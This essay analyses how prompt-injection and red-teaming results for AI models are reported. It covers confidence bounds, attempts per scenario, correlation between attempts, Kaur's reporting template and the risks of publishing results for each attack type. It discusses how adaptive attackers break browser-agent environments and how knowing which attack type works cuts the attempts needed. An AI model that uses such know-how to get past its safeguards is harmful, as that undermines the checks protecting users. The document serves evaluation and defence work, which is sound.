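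Each scenario counts as one trial, so the figure estimates how often these attackers, with the number of attempts they had, would succeed at least once in a similar scenario. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 2.3%. A model that attackers could break in one such scenario out of 100 would still have a 27% chance of showing no successful attacks in this test (own calculations), so "solved" is too strong a description.

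The number of attempts in each scenario doesn't affect the 2.3%, but it determines which rate the 2.3% bounds. This is ASR@1 if the attackers had one attempt per scenario, and ASR@100, a much stronger result, if they had 100. The headline figure doesn't include the number of attempts, so that is the first thing to look up in the card.

To apply the result to browser attacks in general, a reader also needs to know how many attack types the testers used. Suppose each scenario faced one type, and the testers drew their types at random from a wider population. With the beta-binomial model, the upper bound on the average success rate over that population would be (own calculations):

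| ρ | One type in all 129 scenarios | 13 types, about ten scenarios each | 129 types, one scenario each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 3.6% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Zero successes are therefore consistent with an average success rate of 2% or of more than 20%, depending on ρ and the number of attack types. The testers can't estimate ρ from a result with no successes, but they know how many types they used. If they tried several types in every scenario, the first column is too pessimistic, and the 2.3% applies to campaigns with that mixture of types.

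Even the last column covers only types that the testers might have drawn. If Anthropic's safeguards were on, the zero applies to the model and its filters together, so a company that uses the model without those filters can't rely on the zero.

### Recovering a correlation from two figures

A report that gives attack success rates for two different numbers of attempts lets a reader estimate figures it may not state. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes such rates from the Opus 5 card. On a prompt injection benchmark, attackers targeting Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

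If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 0.5% would rise to 7.2% within 15 attempts. The reported 5.5% is lower because some scenarios are easier to break than others. A Beta distribution that matches both reported rates implies a correlation of about 0.05 between attempts on the same scenario, or between 0.03 and 0.07 allowing for rounding of the single-attempt rate (own calculations). This figure can't be used as the correlation within attack types, because estimating that would require results for each type.

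The 15 attempts also differ from those of an attacker who studies the model. Damianakis and Psounis explain that Anthropic and Google run this benchmark by replaying a fixed set of attacks from a public competition. The 2.0% therefore measures resistance to attacks that already existed. Damianakis and Psounis quote a warning in the Opus 5.5 card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

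It is also unclear how precise the figures are. The benchmark's open release has 41 scenarios. If Anthropic used only those, 2.0% can't be the share of scenarios broken, because one out of 41 is 2.4%. It would have to be an average over many possible sets of 15 attacks, and its precision would still be limited mainly by the small number of scenarios.

Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes more data than showing that a model's failure rate is low. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, while 299 prompts without a failure are enough to put a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The same formula gives about 4,800 attempts per model to detect a fall from 0.5% to 0.2% (own calculation). Detecting a large gap takes far fewer attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate within 15 attempts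 was 20.0%, ten times that of Opus 5, and sampling error is unlikely to explain that gap. The gap between Opus 5 (2.0%) and Mythos 5 (2.6%) could easily be chance unless the test was very large.

### A low rate per attack can hide many broken environments

An earlier Anthropic page about its browser extension gives the number of attempts, which allows a fuller analysis. An adaptive attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards and 1.4% succeeded with the newest ones. Each figure is based on between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts.

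At 100 attempts per environment, 2,200 attempts cover 22 environments. A 1.4% success rate is about 31 successes, which could all have come from one environment or been spread over all 22. The attacker may therefore have broken anywhere from 5% to 100% of the environments (own calculations). A count of the environments broken at least once would show the actual share, which matters to someone deciding whether to let the agent read untrusted web pages.

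The correlation also affects which comparisons are reliable. If the 2,200 attempts were independent, the 95% interval around 1.4% would run from 0.9% to 1.9%. If attempts in the same environment have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9 and the interval runs from almost zero to about 3%. After this correction, the drop from 8.0% to 1.4% is still clear, but Opus 4.5's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a rate of 2.4% with the same safeguards, no longer is (own calculations). Comparing the models environment by environment might still show a difference, but outsiders would need the results for each environment.

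### Evaluators outside the developers

Most public figures come from developers' own tests, but Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker publishes results for many developers' models. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the lowest rate in the tracker. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

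UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the same test as "15 different attacks". The phrase "within 15 attacks" could mean either 15 tries with one attack or one try with each of 15 attacks, which are different designs, as in Tests A and B. Even "15 different attacks" leaves the number of attack types unclear, because different texts may share a technique.

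In Google's own tests, Argon followed injected instructions in 0.7% of cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*. If a case is a single attempt, and attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 10% (own calculation), well above the tracker's 2.3%. The two tests may use different attacks, or the successes in Google's test may cluster in a few scenarios. Both figures can be right, but a reader can't combine them without knowing what Google counts as a case.

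An outside evaluator removes one conflict of interest but doesn't always add independent evidence. Anthropic uses Gray Swan's benchmark and attack tool in its own cards, so even if a card and the tracker agree about a Claude model, both may miss the same failures. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's model still ranked last.

### Kaur's review and reporting template

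Kaur looked at nine public reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in them gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. The Claude 2 result, four of 328 prompts, fits that description. None of the reports said how strongly the trials depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it doesn't cover the more detailed cards of 2026 because its newest report dates from May 2025.

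Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each category of harm and each model. It starts with the harm, the threat model, the attack procedure and the trial unit. The developer then gives the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and ρ or an upper limit on it, followed by two upper bounds, one that ignores the correlation and one that models it. For comparisons between models, the developer states in advance the smallest difference the test should detect.

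The next group of fields concerns how much a clean run should change a reader's beliefs. It includes the attack's success rate against a model known to be capable of the failure, its success rate against an acceptable model, and the resulting likelihood ratio. Other fields cover generalisation, such as how the model responds to rephrased versions of the same request and how often attacks from families left out of development succeed. In the last field, the developer says whether the failure might be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If so, Kaur wants the developer to name the other evidence it relies on.

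Many entries would be identical for Tests A and B, including 1,000 trials, no failures and an exact upper bound of 0.30%. The entries would differ in the correlation fields, where both teams would have to assume a value. The template has no field for the number of attack types or the results for each one. Adding a list of types, with attempts and successes for each, would let readers see the difference directly.

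Developers may also need to change what they count as one trial. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. If developers start counting conversations instead of prompts, their new failure rates won't be comparable with the old ones, even if both are called "attack success rate".

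### Publishing coverage

Damianakis and Psounis propose that benchmark designers publish the techniques in their attack sets and include every class of technique. Evaluators would report results for each class beside the overall success rate, and red-teamers would report how many techniques appear among their successful attacks. Google apparently has some of this information, since its automated red-teaming system is rewarded for finding new ways to manipulate the model. But Damianakis and Psounis note that Google publishes neither its list of strategies nor coverage figures.

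Their measure, unlike the distance between texts, doesn't rise with surface edits. It also works for adaptive attackers, because the list of techniques stays fixed while the attacks change.

However, the number of techniques that succeed depends on the attacker as well as the model. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, each of the four adaptive attackers succeeded in between one and five of the six classes. A developer that used a weak attacker could report low coverage and make a model look safer. When no attack succeeds, coverage in this sense is zero for both Test A and Test B.

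For safety claims, it is more useful to report how many attack types the testers tried and how many attempts they made with each. Without the attempts, a reader can't tell whether the model resisted a technique or the testers rarely tried it. For example, 54 of the 132 sub-techniques in AutoPI's taxonomy never appeared in a successful attack during its full sweep of AgentDojo. But AutoPI stopped at its first success in each scenario, so some may be missing only because they came late in the order.

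### Reasons for publishing less

Publishing results for each attack type could help attackers. Suppose one of 20 types works on 10% of attempts and the rest never work. An attacker who picks a type at random for each attempt needs 200 attempts on average to succeed once, while an attacker who has read which type works needs ten (own calculation). The difference matters little to someone attacking an open model on their own computer, but it could be decisive if a service suspends accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages.

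Much of this risk comes from the names of the attack types. A developer could publish a table showing that type A succeeded in none of 50 attempts and type B in six of 50, without naming either type. Readers could still calculate ρ, the average rate and the highest rate. They couldn't check whether the list included an attack they were worried about, but an outside auditor with access to the names could. The developer could also add the names once it had fixed the weakness. Partial publication already has precedents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on redaction scope and transparency, and the open release of the competition benchmark includes 95 attack texts for 28 of its 41 scenarios.

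The work required is a more serious objection to some proposals than to others. Kaur says that developers already hold all the data the template needs. This is plausible for the numbers of trials and failures, but less so for the attack's success rate against an acceptable model or the distance between test attacks and real ones, both of which are hard to measure. A developer with 20 categories of harm would have to fill in 440 fields for every model (own calculation). Reporting the numbers of trials and failures first would give readers most of the benefit for little work.

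Testing more types costs money too, though perhaps not much for a large developer. AutoPI's full sweep of AgentDojo made about 305,000 calls to an open model and used roughly 96 GPU-hours.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a type of attack, and Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that another taxonomy would give different coverage figures. Their percentages would fall whenever somebody added a technique to the list, even if the model and the attacks stayed the same. A developer can avoid committing to one taxonomy by giving each attack template a code and publishing its counts with its labels from more than one taxonomy. Readers who disagree about the categories could then regroup the results and recalculate the bound.

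Publishing the categories of attack in a test may also lead developers to train against those categories and neglect the rest. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test material private. They could publish the number of categories and the results for each but keep the attacks secret, which would also make it harder for attackers to reuse them.
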